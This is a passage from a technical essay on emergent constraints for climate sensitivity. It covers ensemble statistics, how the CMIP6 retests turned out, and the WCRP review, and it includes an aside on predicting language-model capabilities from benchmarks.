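M is a "representative" climate model, which the ensemble average would approach if centres kept building models of the present kind. Rᵢ is the difference between model i and M, and U is the discrepancy between M and the Earth. Astfalck, Williamson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* that this decomposition requires only two judgements, that the climate models are exchangeable with one another and that each has the same covariance with the Earth. Near-copies of one model would violate the first judgement, so researchers apply it to a selected subset of models.

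Rougier, Goldstein and House (2010), in *A new statistical framework for analysing multi-model ensembles*, derived the error of an average over m climate models:

variance of (Earth − average) = Var(U) + Var(R)/m

More models reduce the second term but not the first. To choose a size for U, Sansom and colleagues set its standard deviation to κ times the spread of the models. A κ of 1 makes the Earth exchangeable with the models, and Rougier and colleagues suggested 1.2 for surface temperature. If the models have a spread of 1 °C, the assumptions give these errors:

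| Assumption | Error of a 25-model average | Error with unlimited models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is the truth plus its own error | 0.20 °C | 0 °C |
| The Earth is one more member | 1.02 °C | 1.00 °C |
| Coexchangeable, with κ = 1.2 | 1.22 °C | 1.20 °C |

The same allowance can widen the uncertainty of a regression. For the temperature-variability constraint, a κ of 1.2 would raise the scatter from 0.59 to 0.71 °C and the total standard deviation from 0.64 to 0.75 °C. But the 1.2 is a judgement about surface temperature, and nobody can estimate the right κ for ECS from data without knowing the Earth's ECS.

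Sansom and colleagues use κ to widen the scatter but give the Earth the same slope as the models, because they argue that a relationship with a well-understood physical basis should hold in both. But a process missing from every model could change the slope as well as the scatter.

### A missing deep ocean

Suppose every climate model in an ensemble has a single layer of water and no deep ocean, and the layer sheds λ watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Let X be the warming after a few decades with 2 extra watts of heating, and let Y be ECS, the warming from 4 extra watts. The single layer settles quickly, so X is 2/λ and Y is 4/λ, and every climate model lies exactly on the line Y = 2X.

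Suppose the Earth has a λ of 1 and a deep ocean that takes up another 0.7 watts for each degree the surface is warmer than the deep water. While the deep water is still cold, the surface warms by only 2/1.7, or 1.18 °C. The line then gives an ECS of 2.35 °C, but the Earth's true ECS is 4 °C. Even a generous κ of 1.2 adds no uncertainty, because the scatter it multiplies is zero. Rougier and colleagues included a separate variance term to guard against false precision when models agree closely.

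Testing the regression inside the ensemble would not expose the problem. In such a test, researchers hold out one climate model, treat it as the Earth, and predict its future from the others. Nowack and Watson-Parris recommend these tests, which can catch an accidental correlation. Here, though, the regression would pass for every held-out model, because that model would also lack a deep ocean.

Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, ran a fuller version of this experiment. They made 50 versions of a one-layer climate and 50 of a two-layer climate, each with different settings. They increased the heating steadily for 140 years, then held it constant for another 140, with random noise throughout. The warming by year 70 predicted the warming by year 140 in both ensembles, because the next 70 years largely continued the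 first 70. It predicted the warming by year 280 well only in the one-layer ensemble. In the two-layer ensemble, the shallow layer settled soon after the heating stopped rising, and the remaining warming depended on the deep ocean.

λ was a nearly perfect predictor in the one-layer ensemble and a weak one in the two-layer ensemble. A variability measure similar to Ψ predicted the warming by year 280 strongly with one layer and hardly at all with two. This does not refute the constraint based on Ψ, since real climate models have deep oceans and year 280 is not equilibrium. But it shows that a tight correlation can be a symptom of models that are too simple. With fewer ways to differ, X and Y are more likely to move together.

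In 2005, Piani and colleagues derived a constraint on ECS from a very large set of versions of one climate model. The relationships were statistically solid within that set, but Sanderson and colleagues report that they were inaccurate when applied to CMIP models, which stood in for the Earth in that test. A constraint found in CMIP can't be tested the same way because no broader collection of models exists.

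Researchers can still look for formulas that the models share. Sanderson and colleagues point out that many CMIP models use similar methods to calculate how much carbon soil releases as it warms. A simple function of soil temperature and plant productivity explains most of the soil carbon in the CMIP5 models but does not reproduce the observed amounts. Sanderson and colleagues therefore suggest that a 2013 constraint on how land carbon responds to warming may amount to calibrating one shared, simplified formula.

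Sometimes a few models include a process that the others leave out, such as the nitrogen cycle, which many climate models lacked until recently. Williamson and colleagues explain that a shortage of nitrogen could limit the extra plant growth from rising carbon dioxide, so models without the cycle may overestimate how much carbon the land will absorb. In a 2014 study of land carbon, two models with a nitrogen cycle lay close to the regression line. This is mildly reassuring, but there were only two, and the study concerned the loss of carbon through warming, not the growth that nitrogen would limit.

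### Giving the Earth its own line

Williamson and Sansom allow for missing processes by giving the Earth its own regression:

Y* = β₀* + β₁*X* + error, with standard deviation σ*

The asterisks mark the Earth's quantities. The intercept β₀*, slope β₁* and scatter σ* are centred on the climate models' values but may differ from them. Setting the possible differences to zero gives the standard method. Williamson and Sansom argue that anyone who accepts even one shared bias that affects Y must accept that the standard range is too narrow.

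To explain how a single planet can have a slope, Williamson and Sansom suggest imagining the next generation of climate models, with better physics and finer grids. The slope across those models would probably be somewhat different, and the generation after that would change it again. The Earth's slope is the value that the slope would eventually reach as models kept improving. A researcher can judge how far that value might be from today's slope by asking how much improvements in the models' physics could change the relationship.

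To quantify that judgement, they ask how confident a researcher is that the relationship holds in reality, using the IPCC's verbal scale, where "likely" means 66%. They split the remaining 34% equally between the two tails of a bell curve, which leaves a 17% chance that the Earth's slope has the opposite sign from the models' slope. For Ψ, the central slope is 12.06, so its standard deviation must be 12.6, almost five times the 2.62 from the regression alone.

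The same 17% sets the other two parameters. If the slope were zero, Ψ would say nothing about ECS, and the line would lie flat at the earlier best guess of 3 °C. The intercept is 1.23 °C, and it gets a 17% chance of exceeding 3 °C. The scatter gets a 17% chance of exceeding 1.5 °C, which is how uncertain ECS was before anyone used the constraint. These are the resulting ranges for ECS:

| Confidence in the physics | Chance of the opposite slope | 66% range | 90% range |
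|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (99%) | 0.5% | 2.19–3.43 °C | 1.59–4.04 °C |
| Very likely (90%) | 5% | 2.09–3.53 °C | 1.36–4.28 °C |
| Likely (66%) | 17% | 1.81–3.79 °C | 0.81–4.75 °C |
| Coin flip (50%) | 25% | 1.56–4.05 °C | 0.32–5.25 °C |

The standard method gives a 66% range of 2.20 to 3.38 °C. Being "virtually certain" of the physics barely widens that range, while considering it only "likely" makes the range about two-thirds wider. Even with 50% confidence in the physics, the range is narrower than the 1.5 to 4.5 °C that the IPCC then considered likely. At that level, though, the bell curves become unrealistic, because the 95% range extends down to −0.45 °C, which would mean that carbon dioxide cools the planet.

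The ranges widen less than the uncertainty in the slope might suggest because a steeper line also has a lower intercept. The possible lines cross near the average climate model, and the Earth's Ψ is close to that average. The 66% range from the lower-tropospheric mixing constraint widens more, from 3.59–5.02 °C under the standard method to 2.61–6.04 °C at "likely", probably because the observed mixing is farther from the model average.

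For both constraints, the middle of the range stays about the same, at 2.8 °C for Ψ and 4.3 °C for mixing, because the Earth's slope and intercept are as likely to be above the models' values as below them. A sceptic who gave even odds that mixing had no connection with ECS would instead average 4.3 °C with the earlier best guess of 3 °C and get about 3.7 °C. The extra variance term that Rougier and colleagues proposed does move the estimate towards the ensemble average, by pulling the Earth's slope towards zero. Sansom and colleagues objected that this makes little sense for a relationship with a physical basis. Their objection is reasonable for snow but much weaker for mixing, whose physical explanation has failed some tests.

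The fixed centre is also why Williamson and Sansom refuse to use their method on data-mined constraints. Centring the Earth's slope on the models' slope is a scientific claim, which a researcher should be able to defend with physics. Without a physical argument, the researcher has no reason to expect a positive or negative slope, so the natural centre is zero.

### The next language model

In capability prediction, the counterpart of the Earth depends on the target. If Y is the score on an agent benchmark, the next language model really is another member of the population, because its developer trains it much as developers trained the others. Anyone with access to the model can soon run the benchmark and see how far its score lies from the fitted line.

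The next model may still not be exchangeable with the earlier ones. In their central regression, Ruan and colleagues treat models with the same benchmark components as exchangeable, but three kinds of change could make that assumption false.

Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning training, which teaches a language model to work through a problem at length before answering, mainly raised scores for logic and mathematics, while knowledge depended more on size. A small reasoning model and a large older model could therefore get the same single summary score but have different strengths. Someone who knew which model was which would expect the reasoning model to do better on a long planning task and worse on a task that depends on obscure facts. Replacing the single score with several components helps only if the components capture this difference and the weights fitted to earlier models still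 apply.

More computation at answer time causes a different problem, because one language model can have several values of Y. Suppose it completes 40% of agent tasks with a small computing budget and 60% with a large one. If researchers measured X with short answers, the model might lie on the line at the small budget and 20 points above it at the large one. They can reduce the problem by treating each combination of model and budget as a separate member and using the same budget for X and Y. But extra computation may help much more on a long task than on a quiz, so the slope could still change.

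A new architecture could be the closest parallel to the missing deep ocean. If a design let a language model remember what it did hours earlier, Y would rise on long tasks, but X would stay the same because short benchmark questions would never use that memory. Testing the regression on older models could not reveal this, since none of them has the memory.

AI researchers can correct for such a change once they have tested a few models of the new kind. They could borrow Williamson and Sansom's approach and give the new kind its own line, centred on the old one. Suppose they initially think the new line might be higher or lower by about 10 percentage points (one standard deviation). They then test five unrelated new models, which score 8 points above the old line on average, with a scatter of 6 points. The average has a standard error of 6/√5, or 2.7 points, so the best estimate of the shift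 is

8 × 10² / (10² + 2.7²) = 7.5 points

with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Five test results have replaced most of the initial judgement. Climate scientists can't do this for ECS, however long they wait for better models, because none of those models is the Earth. For AI, the weak point is the first model of a new kind, when forecasters have only their judgement to go on.

### From benchmarks to real work

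The gap between model and reality returns if the target is performance in real work, because an agent benchmark, like a climate model, is a simplified version of the world. Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and a fixed way to check the result, while a real assignment may have neither.

For example, suppose success in a job requires both the skill a benchmark measures and noticing when the instructions are wrong. If every current language model notices half the time, independently of that skill, a model that scores 90% on the benchmark will succeed in only 45% of assignments. Adding more language models to the regression would make the benchmark forecast more precise, but the 45-point gap between benchmark score and job success would remain, like the discrepancy U in an average of climate models. If a developer then trained a model to notice 80% of the time, a model with the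 same benchmark score would succeed in 72% of assignments, and a correction based on the older models would be too pessimistic.

Researchers can measure this gap, unlike the Earth's ECS. They can give several language models real assignments, have experienced people judge the results, and regress success at work on benchmark scores. Such trials are slow and expensive, and their results apply most safely to the kinds of job sampled. A trial in software companies would be weak evidence about hospitals, where the instructions, the checks and the consequences of a mistake are all different.

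## Constraints from one generation of climate models tested on the next

Nobody can check an ECS constraint against the Earth, but modelling centres release a new generation of climate models every few years, and researchers can check whether the relationship between the predictor and ECS also appears in the new models. Researchers could not have chosen the predictor to fit models that didn't exist yet.

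An early round of these checks went badly. Five of the 19 predictors that Caldwell and colleagues examined dated from before CMIP5, so they calculated all five for the CMIP5 models. The southern hemisphere energy balance, a strong predictor in CMIP3, had almost no correlation with ECS in CMIP5. The seasonal cycle of temperature had a weak correlation in every generation, and the sign changed from one generation to the next. Two more predictors came from a 2012 study by Fasullo and Trenberth, who mapped the correlation between tropical humidity and ECS across the CMIP3 models and picked the two zones where it was strongest. In CMIP5 the correlation vanished from one zone, and in the other it weakened and moved closer to the surface. Picking the strongest zones on a map means searching through many candidates, and if the map is noisy, the strongest zones will be in different places in the next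 generation of models.

Only the contrast in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern midlatitudes kept its strong correlation, but Caldwell and colleagues doubted the explanation for that predictor and never rated it credible.

A real constraint can also disappear between generations. According to Caldwell and colleagues, this could happen if modellers added a process that changed what ECS depends on, or if they all corrected their models to match the observed predictor, which would leave no differences in the predictor to fit a line through. Caldwell's team found it hard to imagine that either had affected their 19 predictors between CMIP3 and CMIP5, but something close to each happened in CMIP6.

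### Eleven constraints refitted on CMIP6

For each of 11 predictors of ECS published before CMIP6, Schlund and colleagues fitted one line to the CMIP5 models and another to the CMIP6 models. Eight predictors had a p-value below 0.05 in CMIP5, and five did in CMIP6. If none of the 11 were related to ECS, about 0.5 would fall below that threshold by chance on average, so five is still more than chance would normally produce. But only three predictors met it in both generations.

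The table shows seven of the 11, with the verdicts that Caldwell and colleagues had reached before CMIP6.

| Predictor | R² in CMIP5 | R² in CMIP6 | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature variability (Ψ) | 0.31 | 0.01 | Uncertain |
| Double rain belt | 0.33 | below 0.01 | No testable mechanism |
| Large-scale mixing | 0.28 | 0.03 | Credible |
| Response of low-cloud reflection to sea temperature | 0.38 | 0.12 | Credible |
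| Both kinds of mixing combined | 0.41 | 0.16 | Not credible |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern midlatitudes | 0.38 | 0.18 | No testable mechanism |
| Seasonal change in marine low cloud | 0.05 | 0.62 | Credible |

The three predictors that passed twice are low-cloud reflection, combined mixing and the cloud contrast. Before CMIP6, Caldwell and colleagues had rated one of these credible, rejected another and found no testable mechanism for the third. Large-scale mixing, which they had also rated credible, lost nearly all its correlation. Seven predictors are too few to judge their method, but their ratings were not much help in predicting which correlations would last.

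Counting significant p-values can also mislead. Small-scale mixing became statistically significant in CMIP6 even though its R² fell from 0.13 to 0.12, which can happen because a weak correlation is easier to detect with more models. The slope for a predictor based on errors in the humidity profile changed from positive in CMIP5 to negative in CMIP6.

The 66% ranges for ECS were 51% wider on average in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, and much of that increase has nothing to do with the predictors. For Ψ, the range widened by 49%, from ±0.73 to ±1.09 °C. Its R² fell from 0.31 to 0.01, which raised the scatter about the line from 83% (√0.69) of the spread in ECS to nearly all of it. That alone would widen the range by about 20%. The CMIP6 models also disagree more about ECS, which widened the range by roughly another 25% and would have done so even if the correlation had held.

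The central estimates rose by 12% on average, from a range of 2.97–3.88 °C in CMIP5 to 3.48–4.32 °C in CMIP6. Some of them also moved closer together. Ψ had given one of the lowest estimates in CMIP5, at 3.03 °C. In CMIP6 it gave 3.71 °C, while the edge of the Hadley circulation gave 3.75 °C and the double rain belt gave 3.84 °C. All three predictors had an R² of 0.01 or less in CMIP6. A nearly flat regression line gives roughly the ensemble's average ECS whatever the observation is, so these estimates agree because the predictors now have almost no effect on them.

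Refitting is a lenient test because the line's slope and intercept are free to change. A stricter test would keep the CMIP5 line and use it to predict the ECS of each CMIP6 model. Schlund and colleagues did not do this, but they compared the averages of the two ensembles. Average ECS rose in CMIP6, but the predictors did not shift in a way that could explain the rise, so the old lines would tend to underestimate the new models' ECS. The equations that Ruan and colleagues preregistered for future language models are subject to the stricter kind of test.

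### The predictor that improved

The R² for seasonal change in marine low cloud instead rose from the lowest of the 11 constraints in CMIP5 to by far the highest in CMIP6. The low CMIP5 value is surprising because Zhai and colleagues had found a strong relationship using CMIP3 and CMIP5 models together. Schlund and colleagues traced the difference to the choice of models. With the CMIP5 models that Zhai and colleagues used, except one whose data were not public, R² was 0.38. Adding 11 more CMIP5 models lowered it to 0.05.

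Ten of those 11 models come in pairs from five modelling centres, such as two versions of Australia's ACCESS model and two from the German MPI group. If a pair shares its cloud formulas, its two points lie close together and the fit in effect counts one model twice. The 11 additions may therefore amount to only about six new pieces of evidence, and a few pairs could be most of the reason the correlation weakened.

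The CMIP6 result is hard to dismiss as luck, because its p-value is below 0.0001, which would survive a correction for 11 tests. The predictor also gives the narrowest range of any in CMIP6, 3.79 ± 0.67 °C. But the relationship looked worthless across all the available CMIP5 models, and it could look worthless again the next time the set of models changes. Schlund and colleagues suspect that other constraints are just as sensitive to which models are included, and that the ensembles researchers normally use are too small.

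### Luck and small samples

A real correlation can weaken in the next generation by chance, because researchers publish the predictors that did well. Suppose a predictor has a true correlation of 0.4 with ECS in every generation. In a sample of 25 independent models, the correlation will exceed 0.55 nearly one time in five. If researchers publish only when it does, the published R² will be at least 0.30, and in the next generation it will typically fall to about 0.16. The combined mixing predictor and the cloud contrast declined by roughly this much, so their declines are compatible with a modest relationship that was initially overestimated. A fall in R² to 0.01 would be unusual for a predictor with a true correlation of 0.4, so it suggests that the relationship changed or never existed.

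In their 2024 study of the Ψ constraint, Williamson and colleagues measured another source of luck, the choice of model runs. Many centres publish several runs of the same historical simulation, and an analyst usually takes one per model. Williamson and colleagues picked the runs at random 1,000 times and recalculated the correlation between Ψ and ECS each time. Across 15 CMIP5 models, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.82, although most draws were much closer to the 0.66 from the standard runs. The choice of runs alone could therefore have hidden the relationship or made it look stronger than it did in the standard runs.

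Across 33 CMIP6 models, the random draws had an average correlation of 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The standard runs gave 0.31, which is on the high side. Schlund and colleagues found an R² of 0.01, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. The spread among the draws helps reconcile these seemingly conflicting published numbers, since both are plausible draws from a relationship that is weak at best.

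### Different clouds

The third explanation is physical, and Schlund and colleagues draw it largely from a 2020 study by Zelinka and colleagues of why so many CMIP6 models have a high ECS. In CMIP3 and CMIP5, models differed in cloud feedback mainly because of low clouds over subtropical oceans. In CMIP6, the high sensitivities are partly due to clouds over the Southern Ocean, around Antarctica.

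The proposed reason is that in some newer models, more of the water in clouds below freezing stays liquid. Warming normally turns ice in these clouds into droplets, which brightens the clouds and limits further warming. A model whose clouds are already mostly liquid has less ice to convert, so this effect is weaker and the model warms more.

Suppose ECS differs between models only because of subtropical clouds, which contribute a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, and Southern Ocean clouds, which independently contribute 0.2 °C. A predictor that tracks the subtropical part perfectly has an R² of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.04), or 0.92. If the Southern Ocean contribution rises to 0.8 °C, the predictor's R² falls to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.64), or 0.43, even though it still tracks subtropical clouds perfectly. If the new Southern Ocean clouds also raise ECS by 0.3 °C on average, the line fitted to the earlier models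 will predict an ECS 0.3 °C too low on average. One change in the models could therefore produce both the weaker correlations and the upward shift in the lines that Schlund and colleagues observed.

The climate scientist Nicholas Lutsko had run into the same problem a few months earlier in *Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?* (2020). For each 5-by-5-degree box of the globe, Lutsko regressed the effect of clouds on the energy balance against surface temperature, then correlated the slopes with ECS across models. In 18 CMIP5 models, the correlation stood out in several regions, most clearly in the northeast Pacific around Hawaii. In CMIP6, the only hints of a correlation were in the Southern Ocean.

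Lutsko suggested that CMIP6 might contain three groups of models: one with low sensitivity, one with high sensitivity because of subtropical clouds, and one with high sensitivity because of Southern Ocean clouds. A predictor from either region would then miss one of the high-sensitivity groups. Lutsko thought the CMIP5 constraints would not necessarily be wrong, but new ones would be harder to build unless the two regions turned out to be linked or someone could rule out one of the groups.

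It might be possible to rule out the high-sensitivity models, because work by Tokarska and colleagues, cited by Schlund and colleagues, suggests that they may overestimate future warming. If the Southern Ocean clouds in those models are unrealistic, the CMIP5 relationships could be more accurate than the CMIP6 ones. If the new clouds are an improvement, the CMIP5 ensemble was missing a source of warming, and its constraints were overconfident. The failure in CMIP6 alone does not show which is the case.

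The cloud explanation came after the constraints failed and excuses the failure, which is convenient for anyone who proposed one. But it can be tested. If it is right, the old predictors should still correlate strongly with the subtropical part of cloud feedback in CMIP6, even where they no longer correlate with ECS. Schlund and colleagues compared them only with ECS. They nevertheless recommend using each predictor of this kind to constrain the process it concerns, and combining several to estimate ECS. A constraint on subtropical clouds would be a more modest result, but it would still hold if models simulated a new kind of cloud over the Southern Ocean.

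*Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks Responsible for Larger Range* examines why ECS varies so much in CMIP6. Clouds respond to carbon dioxide within days or weeks, before the surface has warmed much. Climate scientists call this response an adjustment and count it as part of the initial heating. The paper reports that CMIP5 models in which clouds amplified warming more tended to have adjustments that reduced the initial heating, so the two effects partly cancelled. In CMIP6 they tend to add up. Models descended from those of two centres, the UK's Met Office and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, seem to account for much of the change. This could explain the wider spread of ECS, but it doesn't explain the weaker constraints well, because a predictor of cloud feedback should track ECS better when heating and cloud feedback rise together.

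### The assumption that failed for Ψ

This doesn't explain the poor performance of the Ψ constraint, which was supposed to reflect every feedback at once, whichever clouds were responsible. It also had the most explicit theory of the 11, so Williamson and colleagues could check the theory's assumptions one at a time. In that theory, ECS is proportional to Ψ × Q₂ₓ / σ_Q, so Ψ can rank climate models by ECS only if the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, Q₂ₓ, and the strength of the weather noise, σ_Q, are unrelated to ECS. Q₂ₓ easily met this condition, with correlations with ECS of −0.17 in CMIP5 and −0.07 in CMIP6.

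Climate models do not output σ_Q, so Williamson and colleagues calculated it from another result of the same theory, σ² = σ_Q²/(2λC). They took σ, the size of the temperature fluctuations, from each model's historical run after removing the trend. They took λ from the run with quadrupled carbon dioxide, and C from the warming rate in the first five years of that run. The correlation between σ_Q and ECS was close to zero in CMIP5 and −0.58 in CMIP6. Using control runs with constant carbon dioxide made no difference.

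A correlation of −0.58 is enough to hide the relationship. For example, if two models have an ECS of 3 and 4.5 °C, equally noisy weather and the same Q₂ₓ, the second has a Ψ 50% higher. But if the noise in the second model is a third weaker, the two have the same Ψ despite their different ECS.

Dividing Ψ by σ_Q restored a strong relationship in both CMIP5 and CMIP6. Williamson and colleagues also returned to their one-box copies of the climate models. When they gave every copy the same σ_Q, the correlations agreed with those in the full CMIP5 models but were generally much higher than those in the full CMIP6 models. When they gave each copy its own σ_Q, the correlations agreed reasonably well with those in the full models of both generations. They concluded that the theory still works and only the assumption about noise had failed.

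That conclusion is too generous, because of how they obtained σ_Q. Substituting σ_Q = σ√(2λC) into the new predictor gives

Ψ / σ_Q = 1 / √(−2λC ln α)

where α is again the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. The size of the fluctuations has cancelled out, and λ has come in. But ECS is Q₂ₓ/λ, with λ taken from the same run, so the new predictor is bound to correlate with ECS to some extent.

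The −0.58 correlation has a similar problem. If temperature fluctuations in the CMIP6 models were unrelated to sensitivity, the formula would still tend to assign a low σ_Q to models with a low λ, which are the ones with a high ECS. The correlation could therefore mean that sensitive models really have calmer weather, or just that variability is no longer related to sensitivity. The formula has the same tendency in CMIP5, but the correlation there was close to zero, so the older models do support the theory.

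An independent measure of the noise could distinguish between the two readings. The simplest way to estimate the noise is to add λT to the net radiation at the top of the atmosphere, but this requires knowing λ. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem rules out using the CMIP6 version as a constraint for the real Earth. They also do not settle why σ_Q became related to ECS. One possibility they raise is that cloud changes lasting less than a year are counted as noise. If so, the new variety of cloud feedbacks in CMIP6 would also affect σ_Q.

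### Snow and ice

Hall and Qu's constraint on snow albedo feedback had none of these problems. Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, found it as strong in CMIP6 as in earlier generations. A related constraint, which uses the yearly retreat of sea ice to predict the feedback from long-term ice loss, also appeared in CMIP6, but it was slightly weaker and had somewhat different characteristics.

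Williamson and colleagues think the snow constraint has lasted because X and Y are essentially the same quantity, which leaves little room for a new process to alter the relationship between them. Y is also a single feedback, so a change in simulated clouds can alter ECS across the whole ensemble without changing X or Y in any model. They expect constraints that predict future warming from recent warming to last for a similar reason. Tokarska and colleagues tested one such constraint and got similar results from CMIP5 and CMIP6.

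Hall and Qu had also hoped that simulating spring snow better would make the models' projections converge. Thackeray and colleagues report that many models have improved, but that a few with poor snow cover, ground reflectivity or ice thickness keep the spread about as wide as in CMIP5. The constraint is still useful because these errors remain in some models.

### Winds and rainfall

*Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate* (Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues, 2021) retested three constraints on quantities other than ECS and found a different outcome for each.

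One constraint concerns the southern hemisphere's jet stream, a belt of strong westerly wind that most models project will shift towards the pole. Models that place the winter jet too close to the equator today tend to project a larger shift. This relationship appeared in CMIP3 and CMIP5, and again in CMIP6 with a similar slope. But in CMIP6 it explained only about 25% of the variance in the shift, compared with about 61% in CMIP5.

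A fall like this doesn't require any change in the relationship. The share of variance that a line explains is

b² × variance of X / variance of Y

In CMIP6, the models agreed more than before on where the jet is now, and about as much as before on how far it will move. The variance of X therefore fell, while the variance of Y stayed roughly the same. Since b also changed little, the share had to fall.

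Simpson and colleagues also ran the stricter test, using the CMIP5 line to predict the jet shifts of the CMIP6 models. The line explained about 32% of the spread in those shifts, slightly more than the line fitted to CMIP6 itself, a difference they attributed to chance. Because many CMIP6 models descend from CMIP5 models, they also checked how independent the test was. Among 22 models with a direct predecessor in CMIP5, the old model's shift did not significantly predict the new one's.

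The constraint considerably reduces the predicted shift in the winter jet. Under a high-emissions scenario, the average model moves the jet 1.81 degrees of latitude towards the pole by the end of the century. Simpson and colleagues used three statistical methods to adjust this forecast for the jet's observed position, and got shifts of between 0.35 and 0.48 degrees. The 95% ranges are wide, from about 3 degrees towards the pole to about 2 towards the equator. The relationship has no accepted mechanism, yet it has lasted through three generations of models, two more than Ψ, which was derived from physics.

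Another constraint concerns large standing waves in the winter winds over the Pacific and North America. Models that simulate bigger waves predict a bigger change in the north–south wind over the southwestern United States. This relationship has a mechanism, which other researchers had confirmed in experiments on a single climate model. The relationship held in CMIP6 with about the same slope, but it explained only 9 to 15% of the variance, depending on the method, compared with about 30% in CMIP5.

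The reason is that the models improved. Several CMIP5 models had greatly exaggerated waves, and their successors mostly do not. In the worst case, a Chinese model, the wave amplitude fell from 5.7 to 3.1. The CMIP5 constraint had implied that the real change in wind would probably be smaller than the average model predicted, and the average CMIP6 model, with smaller waves, does predict a smaller change. This is about as good a test as a constraint on future climate can get before the change is observed. The constraint now does little to narrow the projections, because its range covers nearly all the CMIP6 models.

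The constraint held up less well when extended to rainfall. In CMIP5, models with bigger waves had larger increases in rain on the US west coast and more drying further inland and in Mexico. Simpson and colleagues found that these correlations depended on six models with exaggerated waves. Without those six, none of the correlations was significant even in CMIP5, and in CMIP6 only the one for southern Mexico remained.

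The remaining constraint, proposed by Allen and Luptowitz in 2017, also concerned rain on the west coast. El Niño winters tend to be wet in California, and models in which this link is stronger seemed to project a larger increase in rain there. The observed correlation between El Niño and Californian rain is between 0.30 and 0.35, but with 67 winters of data its 95% range is 0.04 to 0.51. That range includes a large share of the models, so the observations would have excluded few of them even if the relationship across models had been perfect.

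The relationship depended on the years used to calculate X. Allen and Luptowitz calculated each model's El Niño link from its simulation of 2006 to 2099, the same period as the rainfall trend they wanted to predict. Simpson and colleagues recalculated it from 1948 to 2014, the only period that anyone can compare with observations, and found no significant correlation in CMIP6 or CMIP5.

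## How the WCRP review and the IPCC weighed emergent constraints

An overall estimate of ECS depends partly on how much weight emergent constraints get relative to other evidence. Two large assessments had to decide this while the CMIP6 results were still coming in. Sherwood and colleagues, a team of 25, wrote one for the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, and left emergent constraints on ECS out of their main calculation. A year later, the IPCC listed them as a line of evidence, but its range was almost the same.

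The WCRP team knew the method well. Sherwood had proposed the mixing constraint, Klein and Zelinka had helped test the 19 published predictors, and Tokarska had worked on a constraint based on recent warming.

### Multiplying the evidence

The team's calculation uses likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of seeing the evidence we have if ECS had a particular value. Suppose one kind of evidence rules out everything below 3 °C and another rules out everything above 4 °C. Each alone gives a very different range, but together they put ECS between 3 and 4 °C. Multiplying likelihoods does the same with softer edges:

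P(λ | all evidence) ∝ P(λ | processes) × P(recent warming | λ) × P(ancient climates | λ)

For the first factor, Sherwood and colleagues assessed each feedback separately and added them up to get λ, the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. Their estimate was 1.30 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.44. They took the heating from doubled carbon dioxide as 4.0 watts per square metre, so ECS would be about 3.1 °C, with a 66% range of 2.3 to 4.6 °C.

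The second factor comes from the warming since the 19th century:

ECS = Q₂ₓ ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN)

ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the change in net heating, and ΔN is the part of that heating the planet is still absorbing. Their central values, 1.03 °C for ΔT, 1.83 watts for ΔF and 0.6 watts for ΔN, give about 3.3 °C. But the likelihood peaks lower, at 2.5 °C, because uncertainty about air pollution gives ΔF a long tail of low values, with its most probable value above the median.

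The team then corrected for where the warming happened. The western tropical Pacific has warmed markedly since 1980 and the eastern part hardly at all, which favours low clouds that reflect sunlight. Climate models and evidence from ancient climates suggest this pattern will not last. If the long-term λ is 1.0 but the pattern has temporarily raised it to 1.5, a planet with an ECS of 4 °C will look like one with 2.7 °C. Allowing 0.5 for this "pattern effect" moved the peak of the likelihood from 2.5 to 3.8 °C.

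The third factor uses the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and a warm period about three million years ago. Together they favour an ECS of around 2.5 °C, and the ice age provides the best evidence against values above 4.5 °C. The table shows the result of multiplying all the factors, and the results when parts of the evidence are left out.

| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
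| Main calculation | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| Without the feedback evidence | 2.4–4.1 °C | 2.0–5.2 °C |
| Without recent warming | 2.3–3.7 °C | 2.0–4.6 °C |
| Without ancient climates | 2.6–4.6 °C | 2.2–6.4 °C |
| With emergent constraints added | 2.7–4.0 °C | 2.4–4.8 °C |

Adding the emergent constraints moved every limit by 0.1 °C. Changing the starting assumption had a larger effect. The top of the 66% range rose from 3.9 to 4.5 °C when the team began by treating all values of ECS, rather than all values of each feedback, as equally plausible.

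### Constraints on single feedbacks

Emergent relationships did enter the main calculation through the assessment of individual feedbacks. For example, Sherwood and colleagues cite the seasonal snow relationship as one reason to trust short-term observations as a guide to albedo feedback.

The WCRP team relied on another emergent constraint for high-latitude clouds. It links how much these clouds brighten in warm spells today to how much they brighten under long-term warming, which makes satellite measurements of the present-day response useful. Two satellite studies implied global feedbacks of −0.06 and +0.07 watts per square metre per degree. The team therefore settled on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.10, although many climate models have a clearly negative feedback there.

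For tropical low clouds, the WCRP team started from a 2017 review by Klein and colleagues of satellite studies, including those by Zhai and colleagues and by Brient and Schneider that also supplied predictors of ECS. Klein and colleagues multiplied the measured response of clouds to conditions such as sea temperature by the change in those conditions that climate models predict. This gave a feedback of 0.3 to 1.7 watts in the regions studied, which cover a quarter of the globe, so the global contribution is about 0.25 watts. The WCRP team raised the standard deviation of this global estimate from 0.11 to 0.16 watts, in case today's clouds are a poor guide to future ones.

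None of this requires regressing ECS on another variable. An error in the tropical cloud measurements would affect one term in a sum, and the other terms would still have their own evidence. In an emergent constraint on ECS, the same measurement has to represent every feedback.

### Why the constraints on ECS stayed out

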